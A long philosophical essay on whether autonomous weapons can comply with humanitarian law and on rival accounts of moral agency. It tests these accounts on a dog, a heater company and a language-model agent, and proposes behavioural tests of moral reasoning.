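The problem arises when a writer moves between a moral claim and a forecast without saying so. Schwarz and Renic write that critics are right to doubt whether autonomous weapons "can align with" the framework of humanitarian law, because its makers designed it with human capacities and limitations in mind. This doubt sounds like a forecast that the weapons will violate the law, but the reason given for it is about whom the law was designed for. A self-driving car can keep to speed limits even though legislators set them with human reaction times in mind.

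The other reply has a similar gap. Bo says, without mentioning human beings, that compliance takes contextual and evaluative judgements, which could begin a specification that any decision-maker might meet. She ties these judgements to humans only when she quotes Woodcock. Heller is right to ask for a separate argument for that step, because Bo gives none.

Asking a critic whether she would let a machine fight if it did comply better than soldiers is one way to find out which claim she is making. Heller quotes two philosophers' answers. Robert Sparrow, a long-standing opponent of the weapons, says that if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be a strong case for using them, regardless of other ethical concerns. Alex Leveringhaus says that one could imagine a technologically perfect killer robot and still oppose it. Sparrow's position therefore depends partly on a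 forecast that could turn out to be wrong. Leveringhaus has to explain why it could be right to forgo a weapon that would save lives, and I don't think any critic can treat that as a minor task.

A critic may also hold both views, provided that if the machines do well, she admits that one of her two reasons no longer holds.

### Popper's asymmetry and "only a matter of time"

The opposing prediction is also hard to falsify. In the abstract of his 2023 article, Heller wrote that it is "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers. He gave no date, so if every such weapon still did worse in 2060, or at any later date, he could say that the time had not come yet.

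The philosopher Karl Popper drew attention to the logic behind this. Nobody can prove that all swans are white by looking at swans, because the next one might be different, but a single black swan refutes the claim. A single black swan also proves the claim that a black swan exists, but no finite number of white ones refutes it, because there may be a black one where nobody has looked. Popper held that scientific claims must be open to refutation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he rejected the rival view, that they need only be open to proof, partly because it would count "unicorns exist" as a scientific statement.

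Heller's claim that it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply better than soldiers is unfalsifiable. One successful machine would confirm it, but no finite record of failures would refute it, because a machine could still succeed later. The pessimists' forecast, in its bluntest form, is that machines will never comply as well as soldiers. This is falsifiable, because one machine that complied as well would refute it, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

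In practice the contrast is less sharp. One good trial might be luck, so refuting "never" would take repeated successes. Evidence can also weaken a claim without refuting it, and thirty years without progress would make the optimistic prediction much harder to believe. Heller is more careful at the end of his article, where he says that the advantages of machines guarantee nothing, though a page later he calls it "highly likely" that they will eventually do better. In 2025 he said he could be wrong if armies found out how to make soldiers perform better, or if the technology never improved enough. But nobody could observe that the technology will never improve enough, and better soldiers would only raise the level that machines have to reach.

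He could repair the prediction by adding a date and a setting. He might say that by 2035 at least one autonomous weapon will be better than trained crews at telling warships from fishing boats in coastal waters. Everyone would then know when to check and what result would prove him wrong.

His rule for using the weapons doesn't need this repair, because it requires a separate comparison for each weapon and kind of fighting. Suppose a navy wants to deploy an autonomous patrol boat. It shows its crews and the boat's software 300 recordings of approaching fishing boats. If the crews would have fired on three of them and the software on nine, the boat fails and the navy may not use it in that kind of fighting. The trial refutes the navy's claim that its boat meets the condition, but not the rule itself, which is a moral principle. The same method could cover mixed teams, if examiners compared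 officers who use a system like Lavender with officers who don't. Bo objects that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, but under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the state, missing figures count against using the weapon.

### Redefining a word and adding a condition

A definition can also protect a claim from evidence. In the 1930s the philosopher Charles Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for one that gives a word a new meaning while keeping the approval or disapproval people already attach to it. Someone who says that true freedom is obedience wants his listeners to feel about obedience as they already feel about freedom. "Judgement" is easy to redefine this way because it is a word of praise, and a person with good judgement usually decides well. If a critic defines judgement as something only a mortal being can exercise, machines lack it by definition.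 But readers may still hear "the machine has no judgement" as a warning that it will decide badly, which the definition gives them no reason to believe.

Supporters of the weapons can do this too. Heller predicts that combat with machines will be more humane than combat with soldiers. He means that it will kill fewer civilians and cause less needless suffering, but "humane" also suggests mercy, which he doesn't claim machines have and considers irrelevant to compliance.

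Heller even describes one capacity in a way that could let a critic avoid refutation. Writing about the children with toy guns, he refers to "the uniquely human ability to discern a potential target's intent", and he agrees that machines will never read minds the way humans do. If a system learned to tell play from attack as reliably as soldiers can, he could drop the word "uniquely" or say that the system was not discerning intent as humans do. Either way, he would have to let the system be used, because his rule depends only on compliance. A critic who used his phrase without his rule could keep saying that the machine lacked the ability.

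In the "no true Scotsman" move, which the philosopher Antony Flew made famous, someone redefines a term only after hearing a counterexample. A man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When his neighbour mentions an uncle in Aberdeen who does, the man replies that no *true* Scotsman would. His first claim was about what people eat, and his neighbour refuted it. He has replaced it with a decision about whom to call a Scotsman, but he still presents it as a claim about what Scotsmen eat. A critic makes the same move when he watches a machine recognise a surrender and replies that it didn't truly recognise anything.

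But an added condition can also be fair, as when a driving examiner asks to see a learner drive at night. After Samuel's program had beaten a champion at checkers, Moor still wanted a substantial record against a variety of opponents before he would call it competent. We would ask the same of a human player who had beaten one champion once. Schwarz and Renic's complaint about the shopping-mall video is similarly fair, because spotting a gun in a mall is a different ability from spotting one in a battle. A realistic trial would answer their complaint.

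Surrender is a harder case. Sparrow argues that recognising a surrender means recognising an intention, and that a machine must also tell real surrenders from feigned ones. Heller suggests that critics turn to feigned surrenders because they may have noticed the limits of the simpler argument. But Heller's footnotes place Sparrow's two points on consecutive pages of one 2015 article, so Sparrow was hardly adding the second to escape a result. Examiners could also test whether machines and soldiers meet the condition by staging real and false surrenders for both. However, the law doesn't seem to require the ability to tell them apart. By Heller's account, soldiers must treat an enemy who clearly signals surrender as out of the fight, whatever they suspect, until he does something hostile. He adds that feigned surrenders would have died out long ago if people could generally see through them.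 If soldiers fail the test as often as machines, it can't show that only machines lack the capacity.

A critic who adds a condition has to say what would satisfy it and apply it to people too. Suppose he says that a machine must know what it is to fear death before it can decide on an attack. If he thinks that fearless decision-makers misread frightened civilians, he has proposed a new test, which the machine may fail. If he says that the fear matters even when it makes no difference to any decision, he is making a moral claim and should stop saying that the machine decides badly. He also has to say whether soldiers who don't fear death may decide on an attack. If he would let them, he is using the condition only to keep machines out.

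Supporters of autonomous weapons can also explain away any case where a system kills the wrong people, by blaming immature technology or poor data and saying that a properly developed weapon wouldn't have done it. Schwarz and Renic respond by quoting the systems theorist Stafford Beer, who saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Blaming the data is reasonable if the developers say what they will change and how many fewer errors they expect in the next trial. If they never commit to a figure, no failure can count against their claim about a properly developed weapon.

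## Accounts of moral agency stated for any kind of agent

A critic who wants to say in advance what would make a machine a moral agent needs a definition of moral agency that doesn't mention humans. Philosophers have written several, few of them with weapons in mind. Applying them all to the same household can show how they work.

A family has trained its dog not to take food from the table. One afternoon the dog takes the son's sandwich and slinks away when his mother comes in. The family also owns a gas heater. The manufacturer has learned that a seal in these heaters can crack and leak carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell, but it still sells them without a warning. When the mother writes to complain of headaches, a language-model agent answers her. The agent combines a language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, with software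 that lets it read emails, search records, keep notes and send replies without a person approving each step. The company has told the agent to offer unhappy customers a discount, but the agent can also find the test reports on the seal.

### Laws for every rational being

In *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant (1785) wrote that the command not to lie binds every rational being, human or not. He thought that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, so it can't rest on facts that merely happen to be true of people. He concluded that the foundation of moral philosophy can't include anthropology.

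Kant's basic principle is to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an act. A heater company's might be "when a fault is expensive to fix, we tell buyers that the product is safe". If every seller did this, buyers would stop believing such assurances, and the company could no longer use them to sell heaters. So it can't will that everyone act as it does. Any agent that can reason can follow this argument, whatever it is made of.

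Kant uses human beings as an example. Later in the same book, titled *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* in an older translation, he says that commands express how laws valid for every will relate to the imperfect will of "this or that rational being, e.g., the human will". A divine will needs no commands, because it does what is right anyway. It seems to follow that a rational machine with no temptations would have no duties, though it would always do what duty requires of us.

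Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, lists four features of a rational agent in Kant's sense: it can understand and reason, set universal moral rules and be subject to them, reason about what to do, and reflect on itself and deliberate. A machine might have all four, but Ulgen also says that "rational being" refers to a human capacity and calls the framework "human-centric". On that reading, no machine could be a rational being whatever it did, and a critic who used the definition would be explicitly requiring human judgement. Kant's own words give this reading little support, since he insisted that the moral law binds non-human rational beings too. Ulgen is more convincing in saying that the capacity for rational conduct is what matters, so people who sometimes act irrationally still qualify.

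The dog doesn't qualify. It usually avoids the table because of past scoldings, and as far as anyone knows, it has never considered whether every dog could take sandwiches. The language-model agent can write out the company's maxim and explain what is wrong with it. A tester could then check whether the explanation affects what the agent does by seeing whether it warns the mother or just offers her the discount.

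Freedom is harder to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thought that morality presupposes a will that can act independently of outside causes, and that we cannot know about this freedom from experience. If he was right, nobody could observe whether a machine or a person has it. Some commentators read him less demandingly. On one such reading, an act is free if we can describe it as the effect of mental causes, and in particular of reason. Evidence that an agent changes its reply when the reasons change would then at least be relevant to whether it is free.

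Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, is more explicit about what a moral agent must be able to do. Tolmeijer and colleagues quote his definition, which begins "For all X" and so covers anything whatever. X is a moral agent if and only if X is an agent and has the capacities to:

- make free choices;
- deliberate about what it ought to do;
- understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

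According to Himma, an agent has mental states, such as beliefs and aims, that can lead it to act. A tree grows leaves, but this isn't an action in his sense. A dog does act, so it is an agent, but Himma says it can't deliberate on reasons, so it isn't to blame if it takes someone's sandwich. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat Himma's account as the standard view and reach the same conclusion about a bear that steals food from campers.

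Free choice requires at least that an agent directly cause its own behaviour. Himma's example of someone who fails this condition is a man whom someone has injected with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. It isn't obvious whether training a language model is like injecting the drug. Developers shape what the model tends to write, but parents also shape what their children tend to do. The drug is different because the man can't resist it, whatever reasons he has. So one could ask whether the model ever departs from its instructions when it has a very good reason to, such as saving a family from carbon monoxide poisoning.

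For Himma, an agent that knows right from wrong must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, notice the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply it to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person. His sample principle is that it is wrong to harm human beings intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. Human beings are part of this standard of correctness because the principle protects them, but a Martian could grasp it as well as we do. Himma adds that all these capacities presuppose consciousness, and his doubts about computers depend in large part on that claim.

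### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of moral agent that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. They begin with what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer attends to when describing a system. At a given level, something is an agent if it has:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
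- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system in state *s* that receives an outside input *x* has the next state *r*(*s*, *x*), where *r* is the rule that determines its next state. Interactivity means that a different *x* can lead to a different next state. Autonomy means that *s* can change without any input, and adaptability means that *r* can change.

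Suppose the family's heater has a modern thermostat that turns it on when the room cools and uses its own clock to turn it off at midnight. After the mother has turned the thermostat down at ten o'clock every night for two weeks, it starts turning itself down at ten. She sees only the dial and the temperature, so at her level the rule has changed and the thermostat is an agent. An engineer who reads its program sees one fixed procedure that stores numbers and looks them up. At the engineer's level the rule never changes, so the thermostat isn't an agent.

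Floridi and Sanders make this a matter of morality by adding a threshold on the features at the chosen level. Suppose one of the features is the amount of carbon monoxide in the room, and the threshold is 30 parts per million. The heating system is morally good if all its actions keep the gas within the threshold and evil if any of them doesn't, so a single leak could make it evil. A nurse who made one serious mistake in forty years would also be evil, unless the observer had set a threshold that allowed for it. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the three criteria for being an agent don't determine it.

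The dog easily qualifies, because it reacts when the mother comes in, gets up when it feels like it and learns new habits. Floridi and Sanders expressly include animals, and they also include organisations, so the heater company can qualify. The language-model agent qualifies at the mother's level of abstraction, because it answers her email, writes again a week later without a reminder and uses its notes on earlier complaints to handle later ones differently. An observer who looked only at the model's parameters, the numbers its developers fixed when they finished training it, would find no adaptability.

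Formosa and colleagues apply the same three criteria but reach the opposite conclusion because they interpret them more strictly. They require an agent to engage directly with its surroundings and pursue its own aims. They count a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent, but not present AI systems, which they say pursue objectives specified by others and can't learn from experience as they run. The point about learning applies less to an AI system that keeps notes. The point about aims still applies to such a system, although a bacterium doesn't choose its aims either.

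Others would say that a definition this broad no longer describes moral agency. Brey (2014), in *Structural Ethics*, sets out what he calls the standard conception. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect it to keep to moral standards, and it is responsible for what it does. The thermostat meets none of these conditions. Brey thinks that only rational adult humans meet them all, though the conditions don't mention humans.

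Deborah Johnson defended the stricter conception in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). In the traditional account, she argued, an action begins with an agent's intending to act, which arises from its freedom. She held that computers can harm people but aren't moral agents, because they have no intendings of this kind. She still denied that they are morally neutral, as rocks are, because people design and use them for purposes, and she wanted moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together. On her view, a definition that leaves out intending to act defines something other than moral agency, so a computer could meet it without being a moral agent.

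Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this. They offer their approach as a complement to the traditional one, and they admit the drawback that it makes the class of moral agents much larger. They also separate accountability from responsibility. As Tolmeijer and colleagues quote them, an agent is accountable for something if it is the source of it and the thing is open to moral assessment, but a responsible agent must also have the right intentional states. So someone who calls a dog a moral agent in their sense needn't blame it for anything. This is a good reply as long as nobody applies conclusions about traditional moral agents to agents that are moral only in the new sense. A manufacturer would make that mistake if it announced that its weapon was a moral agent in the new sense and was therefore fit to decide on attacks.

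Whatever level of abstraction an observer chooses, the machine was still made by people. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It also discusses whether a program that changes itself could become autonomous enough that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Choosing a level can't settle that question, because the thermostat has a designer even though only the engineer, and not the mother, sees one when looking at it.

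### How a company can make a judgement

Christian List and Philip Pettit ask more of a company in *Group Agency* (2011), because they want to know when it is fair to hold a group responsible. They give three conditions:

- the group faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do right or wrong;
- it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options morally;
- it has the control it needs to choose between them.

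List and Pettit use a fact about voting to argue that a company itself, and not only its members, can make judgments. Suppose three directors agree that the company should recall the heaters if the leak is dangerous, a new seal would fix it, and the company can afford the recall. They then vote as follows.

| | Dangerous? | New seal works? | Affordable? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | no | no |
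| Director B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

No director favours a recall, but each of the reasons that together require one has majority support. If the board votes on the recall directly, the company rejects a conclusion that follows from those reasons. If it votes on the reasons and accepts what follows, the company concludes that it should recall the heaters, although every director disagrees. A group that wants its judgements to be consistent therefore can't always adopt the majority's opinion on every question. It needs a procedure, and some procedures can lead it to a judgement that none of its members holds.

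The heater company meets all three conditions. It could warn its customers or keep quiet, it had the test reports and a board to consider them, and it could make sure someone sent the warning letters, whoever held that job. Holding it responsible doesn't excuse the directors, who may be to blame for their own parts in the decision. People waiting at a bus stop don't meet the conditions as a group because they have no way to form a judgement together, and the dog doesn't meet them because it can't judge its options morally.

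The language-model agent faces much the same choice as the company and can read the same reports. If it can also weigh them morally, the remaining question is how much control it has. If the company's software blocks every message that mentions safety, the agent lacks control over whether the mother gets a warning, just as a human clerk would if the company intercepted the clerk's letters.

List and Pettit's conditions don't mention human beings, even though existing companies make their judgements through human members. If the heater company used software to handle complaints, and later to conduct safety reviews, one could still ask whether the company had the evidence, understanding and control that the conditions require.

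### Responding to reasons and understanding them

Semler's four capacities for moral agency are action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Semler lists them to argue that none requires consciousness, but they can also serve as a specification of moral agency.

To act in the relevant sense, a being needs beliefs, desires and intentions that cause what it does. Some philosophers identify beliefs with representations inside the believer, others with patterns of behaviour that make sense if we ascribe the belief, and others with states defined by their causal links to perception, other mental states and behaviour. The dog very plausibly believes that there is a sandwich on the table. The language-model agent fits the behavioural theory fairly well, since it looks up the seal and writes according to what it finds. We would need to know more about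 what goes on inside it to apply the other theories.

Having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. Semler suggests that someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A being with moral concepts should also be able to tell morality from convention. A director who comes to a board meeting in pyjamas breaks a convention that the chair can waive, but the chair can't make it all right to poison the customers.

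Semler then adds that a moral agent must apply moral concepts in sophisticated ways, "like the ways in which humans use them". This brings humans back into the definition without specifying which human uses count, and people also misuse moral concepts, for example by calling a result "unfair" when they mean that they lost. A tester can avoid the comparison with humans by asking whether the being applies its concepts correctly to new cases, combines them freely with others and distinguishes them from conventions.

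A being is responsive to moral reasons when it notices the morally relevant features of a situation, treats them as reasons for or against an act, and changes its decision when those reasons change. Someone can have one of these abilities without another. Semler, for example, describes a person who knows that causing pain is a reason against an act but has trouble recognising pain in people's faces.

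A tester could send the language-model agent three versions of the mother's email. In the first, her headaches began when she first lit the heater. In the second, the heater has been in the garage since before the headaches began. The third is the same as the first, except that a baby sleeps in the room with the heater. An agent that responds to reasons will tell her to turn the heater off in the first case and will treat the third as even more urgent. In the second, it may mention the seal, but it won't blame the heater for her headaches. If it offers the same discount every time, it hasn't shown that reasons guide its decisions, even if it writes well about safety when asked.

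A being might get all this right by following a rulebook without grasping why the rules are there. So Semler also requires moral understanding, and borrows an account of it from the philosopher Alison Hills. She lists six abilities involved in understanding why something is so. Take the claim that the company was wrong to sell the heaters without a warning. The explanation is that it knew they could poison people, while the buyers had no way of knowing. A similar claim is that a landlord was wrong to let a flat with a rotten balcony, because he knew it would collapse under a person's weight and the tenant couldn't tell. Someone who understands why the company was wrong can:

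1. follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that the company was wrong, or probably was, on hearing what it knew and what the buyers didn't;
4. conclude that the landlord was wrong on hearing about the balcony;
5. give the right explanation on hearing only that the company was wrong;
6. give the right explanation on hearing only that the landlord was wrong.

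A pupil who had memorised the story of the heater might manage the fifth task but would probably fail the fourth and sixth, because they involve a case the pupil hasn't studied. A tester could also add a similar case in which nobody is deceived, such as the company selling a cracked heater for scrap to a dealer who knows about the seal. A being that still objects that the buyer didn't know is repeating the story without understanding why the buyer's ignorance mattered.

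Most of these tasks require language, which makes them easier for a language-model agent than for some people. A nurse may see that a colleague is treating a patient badly but be unable to say what is wrong. Semler cites Paulina Sliwa's objection that accounts like Hills's confuse moral understanding with being able to put it into words. For Sliwa, moral understanding is knowing right from wrong. The nurse shows that knowledge by stepping in, so a fair test would look at what people and machines do as well as at their explanations.

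Semler also appeals to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human, and so uses moral concepts as we do, but has no experiences. The argument mentions humans but doesn't define the capacity by reference to them. If ordinary adults have the capacity, and having it depends only on how a being functions, then the zombie must have it too. The zombie is therefore an example of a being that has the capacity without being conscious, but it doesn't show which human functions the capacity requires. No present machine functions exactly like a human, so anyone testing a machine still has to examine the separate abilities.

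Semler considers the objection that an account like this dilutes moral agency, and answers it differently from Floridi and Sanders, whose criteria Semler calls highly revisionary. Semler argues that the being in question acts for moral reasons and understands them, which is most of what the traditional account required. Anyone who still denies that it is a moral agent has to name the capacity it lacks and explain why a moral agent needs it. Semler admits that this may only shift the burden of proof, and that it won't persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions.

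On this account, animals, young children and simple chatbots aren't moral agents. Companies may or may not be. Semler expects the four capacities to be hard to build into AI systems, but the emails about the heater show how one could begin to check for them.

### What a system can do and how it does it

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when an AI system would have an ethics of its own rather than one its designers imposed. Lu requires three capacities that work together. Moral reasoning is the ability to work out which principles to follow, as well as to apply principles that others supply. Moral intentionality is the intention to do what is right according to principles the system has reached by its own reasoning. Moral reflection is the ability to examine those principles and revise them when the system finds that they conflict. Lu defines all three by function and doesn't require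 consciousness for them. Lu thinks moral agency also depends on what responsibility and autonomy require, so having the three capacities wouldn't by itself make a system a moral agent.

Lu says that what matters is which tasks a system can perform, regardless of the process it uses. But Lu denies that current language models are capable of moral reasoning partly because of their process, which is to produce moral judgements by predicting the next token (a short piece of text). A language model writes every sentence this way, so if predicting tokens ruled out moral reasoning, nothing a model wrote could count as evidence of it.

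Lu's other reason is that current models can't work out for themselves which principles they should follow. This is a testable claim about capacity. A tester could give a model twenty cases without any principles, ask it to judge them and propose a principle that fits its judgements, and then describe a case in which that principle has a terrible result. A model that reflects would revise the principle or give a reason for accepting the result. A model that doesn't might just repeat the principle, or drop it at the first sign of disapproval. The outcome would be evidence for or against Lu's claim, even though the model would be predicting tokens in both cases.

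Lu's own comparison with board games also counts against the argument from process. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules that people had written. AlphaGo learned much of its Go play for itself and found moves that professionals later studied. Lu thinks it reasonable to credit AlphaGo with insight into Go, while accepting that it picks each move by calculating which is most likely to win. If a machine can have insight into Go by calculating odds, it's hard to see why predicting tokens should rule out insight into ethics. Lu could reply that AlphaGo deserves the credit for the quality and novelty of its play. But then we should judge language models by the quality and novelty of their moral reasoning.

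A system's history raises a similar problem. Lu says that a military drone that learns from rewards to spare medics hasn't revised its moral framework and has only learned to earn points. That may well be true of the drone, but parents also teach honesty with praise and scolding, and a grown woman's honesty can still be her own. She can ask whether her parents were right, and might decide they were too strict about white lies. An observer can look for this moral reflection without knowing how she was brought up.

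Lu's account still refers to humans in one respect. Among the signs that an AI system has its own morality, Lu includes that human moral agents can learn from its behaviour and that it influences theirs. This is sensible as evidence, just as professional Go players' interest was evidence of AlphaGo's skill. It would be a poor requirement, because a system could then no longer count as having its own morality once people stopped listening to it.

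### Where the verdicts differ

Some of the verdicts below are the authors' own, and others come from applying their conditions to cases they didn't discuss. For example, Lu wrote about AI systems, and List and Pettit wrote about groups. Lu's row is about having an ethics of one's own, and Floridi and Sanders's row is about moral agency without responsibility.

| Account | Dog | Company | Language-model agent |
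|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | no: it doesn't act on principles | unclear whether it has one rational will | depends on what freedom requires |
| Himma | no: it acts but can't deliberate | no, if it must itself be conscious | no, unless it is conscious |
| Floridi and Sanders | yes | yes | yes, at the customer's level |
| List and Pettit | no: it can't judge right and wrong | yes, with suitable procedures | possibly, if it can judge and has enough control |
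| Semler | no | perhaps | simple chatbots no, others open |
| Lu | no: it can't work out principles | possibly, if it revises its own principles | no, at present |

The disagreement about the dog is mostly about what "moral agent" means. All sides could agree that the dog learns, wants things and doesn't deliberate about right and wrong. Floridi and Sanders call it a moral agent only because they drop the requirement to deliberate.

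Whether a company can be a moral agent depends partly on whether several people can make up one agent. Himma's condition of consciousness seems to exclude the company, since its directors are conscious but the board has no experiences of its own. List and Pettit hold that a company's procedures are enough if they give it judgement and control.

The disagreement about the language-model agent is partly factual. People can test whether its replies follow the reasons, whether it can explain a new case, and whether it revises a principle that leads to something terrible. Good results would give Semler grounds to count it as a moral agent and Lu grounds to change the verdict on current models. They wouldn't persuade Himma without evidence that the agent was conscious, and they wouldn't satisfy a Kantian who thinks moral agency requires a freedom nobody can observe.

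A system might meet all these definitions and still be bad at deciding whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. Himma requires correct answers only in paradigm cases. Bombing a refugee camp where people are knitting socks for soldiers is a paradigm case, but the strike on al-Baghdadi that divided the experts in Quebec isn't. Semler says that moral agents needn't have a correct moral theory, and most adults are moral agents even though no army would ask them to approve an air strike. Conversely, a specialised system might judge air strikes very well but be unable to explain why selling someone a leaking heater is wrong.

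## Consciousness, emotion and uncodified judgement as required capacities

Critics who say that machines lack a capacity required for moral agency most often name consciousness, emotion, or a kind of judgement that nobody can write down as rules. These capacities can be described without mentioning humans, since a dog can be in pain and an alien might feel guilty. A critic who requires one of them is therefore not simply requiring that the agent be human. But she still has to show that moral decisions need it, and there has to be a way to find out whether a machine has it.

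### Feeling pain and having reasons

A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in the state it is in. Sentience is the part of phenomenal consciousness that feels good or bad, such as the pain of a toothache. Philosophers distinguish both from access consciousness, which a being has when information is available to its memory, reasoning and other systems. For example, a man whose dentist has numbed his jaw feels no pain but can still know that his tooth is infected and decide to have it removed. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness but denies that they need phenomenal consciousness.

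Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that they need sentience. Her "moral zombies", like the zombie Semler appeals to, act as we do but feel nothing. They give to charity and sometimes betray their friends, without any pity or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail and there is nothing it is like to be one. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

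1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them.
3. Nothing matters to a being that feels nothing.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

According to Véliz, when a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping, her aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction and does not know what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. Here she follows the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some feeling.

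Semler replies that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and that many desires have no particular feel. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel any longing for it. On this view, a robot wants to help if it looks for people in difficulty, chooses between ways of helping them, and stops when someone declines its help. Véliz would say that nothing is at stake for the robot, but she then needs a reason why only felt desires count. Her main reason is that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.

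She thinks some sense of pleasure and pain is enough, even if it doesn't include the same pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks how such limited experience could teach anyone so much about the suffering of others. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and a depressed friend may resent the suggestion that it is. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but many people understand that it is wrong to cause it, and why, so they must have learned this partly from something other than their own pain.

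A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. A nurse with this condition who changed the dressings on burns would have to learn from her patients' faces and words when to stop. She might well be more careful than colleagues who relied on their own sense of what ought to hurt. Véliz could answer that this nurse knows other bad feelings, such as grief. Any human example is open to the same reply, and Semler admits that the possibility of moral understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative, because no such being exists.

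Semler's strongest point is that the usual human way of doing something may not be the only way. People often notice that an act is cruel because they wince at it, but they can also notice it by reading a report. Véliz describes feeling as a laboratory in which we imagine an act, flinch at the thought of the harm and decide against it. This account explains how feelings help people decide well. It also suggests that beings without feelings will decide worse, which is testable.

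In 2021 Véliz claimed more specifically that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms can't judge the purpose people made them for and change what they do. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive colleges whose diplomas don't help graduates get work. It looks for people in poor districts who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, without assessing whether this is right.

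A tester could now give that job to a language-model agent, along with the evidence about the diplomas, and then ask it to find students in the same districts for free evening classes with a good record. If the agent objected to the first task, explained why and helped with the second, this would count against the claim that reasons can't change what such a system does. One success wouldn't be enough, because chatbots sometimes change their answers for very bad reasons. If the agent helped with both, or refused both because they involved poor people, the claim would be more plausible. Véliz could still say that a successful agent doesn't *feel* the pull of the reasons, but then she would have to give up the claim that only a feeling being can change course when given a good reason.

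She also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them may escape responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. She adds that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because it doesn't value freedom. Semler agrees that some forms of praise would be pointless for a being that can't enjoy them, but thinks a zombie that had harmed someone, knew that this was wrong and offered compensation could still be responsible.

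### Emotion, empathy and compassion

Raffaele Rodogno thinks a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means and so could not use the word correctly. Semler reports that Rodogno compares such a being to a blind woman whose device tells her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can say that tomatoes and fire engines are the same colour, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why some colours are calming, because that depends on how they look.

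Semler answers that the blind woman has the concept of red even if she can't make every inference a sighted person makes. She can also learn that blue calms people, and might guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. Whether a system without feelings would misuse "wrong" is an empirical question.

Rodogno's comparison suggests testing machines on cases where someone is humiliated but not physically hurt. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint make an old man hold out his papers for ten minutes while they imitate his stammer. Nobody touches him, and the delay does him no harm. A being that knew only about injuries and delays might see nothing wrong. If a machine judged many new cases of this kind badly but did well on cases of physical harm, Rodogno would have evidence that it lacked what emotion supplies. If it did well on both, he could say that it had borrowed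 its answers from people who had felt humiliated and written about it, which may be true, but the blind woman also learned about colours from people who could see.

Others argue from the clinical case of psychopaths, who show little guilt, remorse or sympathy, though many are quite intelligent. If psychopaths are not moral agents, perhaps it is because they lack empathy. Kennett objected in *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) that researchers also say autistic people lack empathy, yet it is not at all clear that autistic people share the psychopath's indifference to morality. The philosopher Driver quotes her as saying that autistic people can realise that other people's interests give them reasons to act, although they may have great difficulty working out what those interests are. On this view, empathy helps people learn what others' interests are, but concern for others can come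 from reason, as Kant thought.

This doesn't show that emotion is unnecessary. Driver cites Victoria McGeer's suggestion that autistic people's moral concern rests on other feelings, such as a strong desire for order. As Semler explains, Elisa Aaltola's *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (2014) instead separates cognitive empathy, working out what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, sharing the feeling. She thinks psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, and that the reverse is true of autistic people. If so, the contrast suggests that affective empathy is what moral agents need.

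The clinical evidence is too unsettled to rely on this heavily. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), a blog post, disputes the claim that autistic people lack moral empathy. It adds that non-autistic people are often bad at empathising with autistic people, which by the same reasoning would make them lesser moral agents in those interactions. There is more agreement about conduct. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* refers to much evidence that at least many autistic people understand morality and that others rightly hold them accountable.

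It is also unclear what psychopaths lack. Véliz follows Neil Levy, who thinks they can report what others call wrong but don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Others read the same research as showing that psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care, in which case they may simply be bad moral agents. Semler points out that psychopaths also have many problems governing their own behaviour, which might explain their conduct even without a lack of empathy. Véliz cites a study in which those who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous. This correlation fits her view but doesn't show that feeling less pain makes anyone callous.

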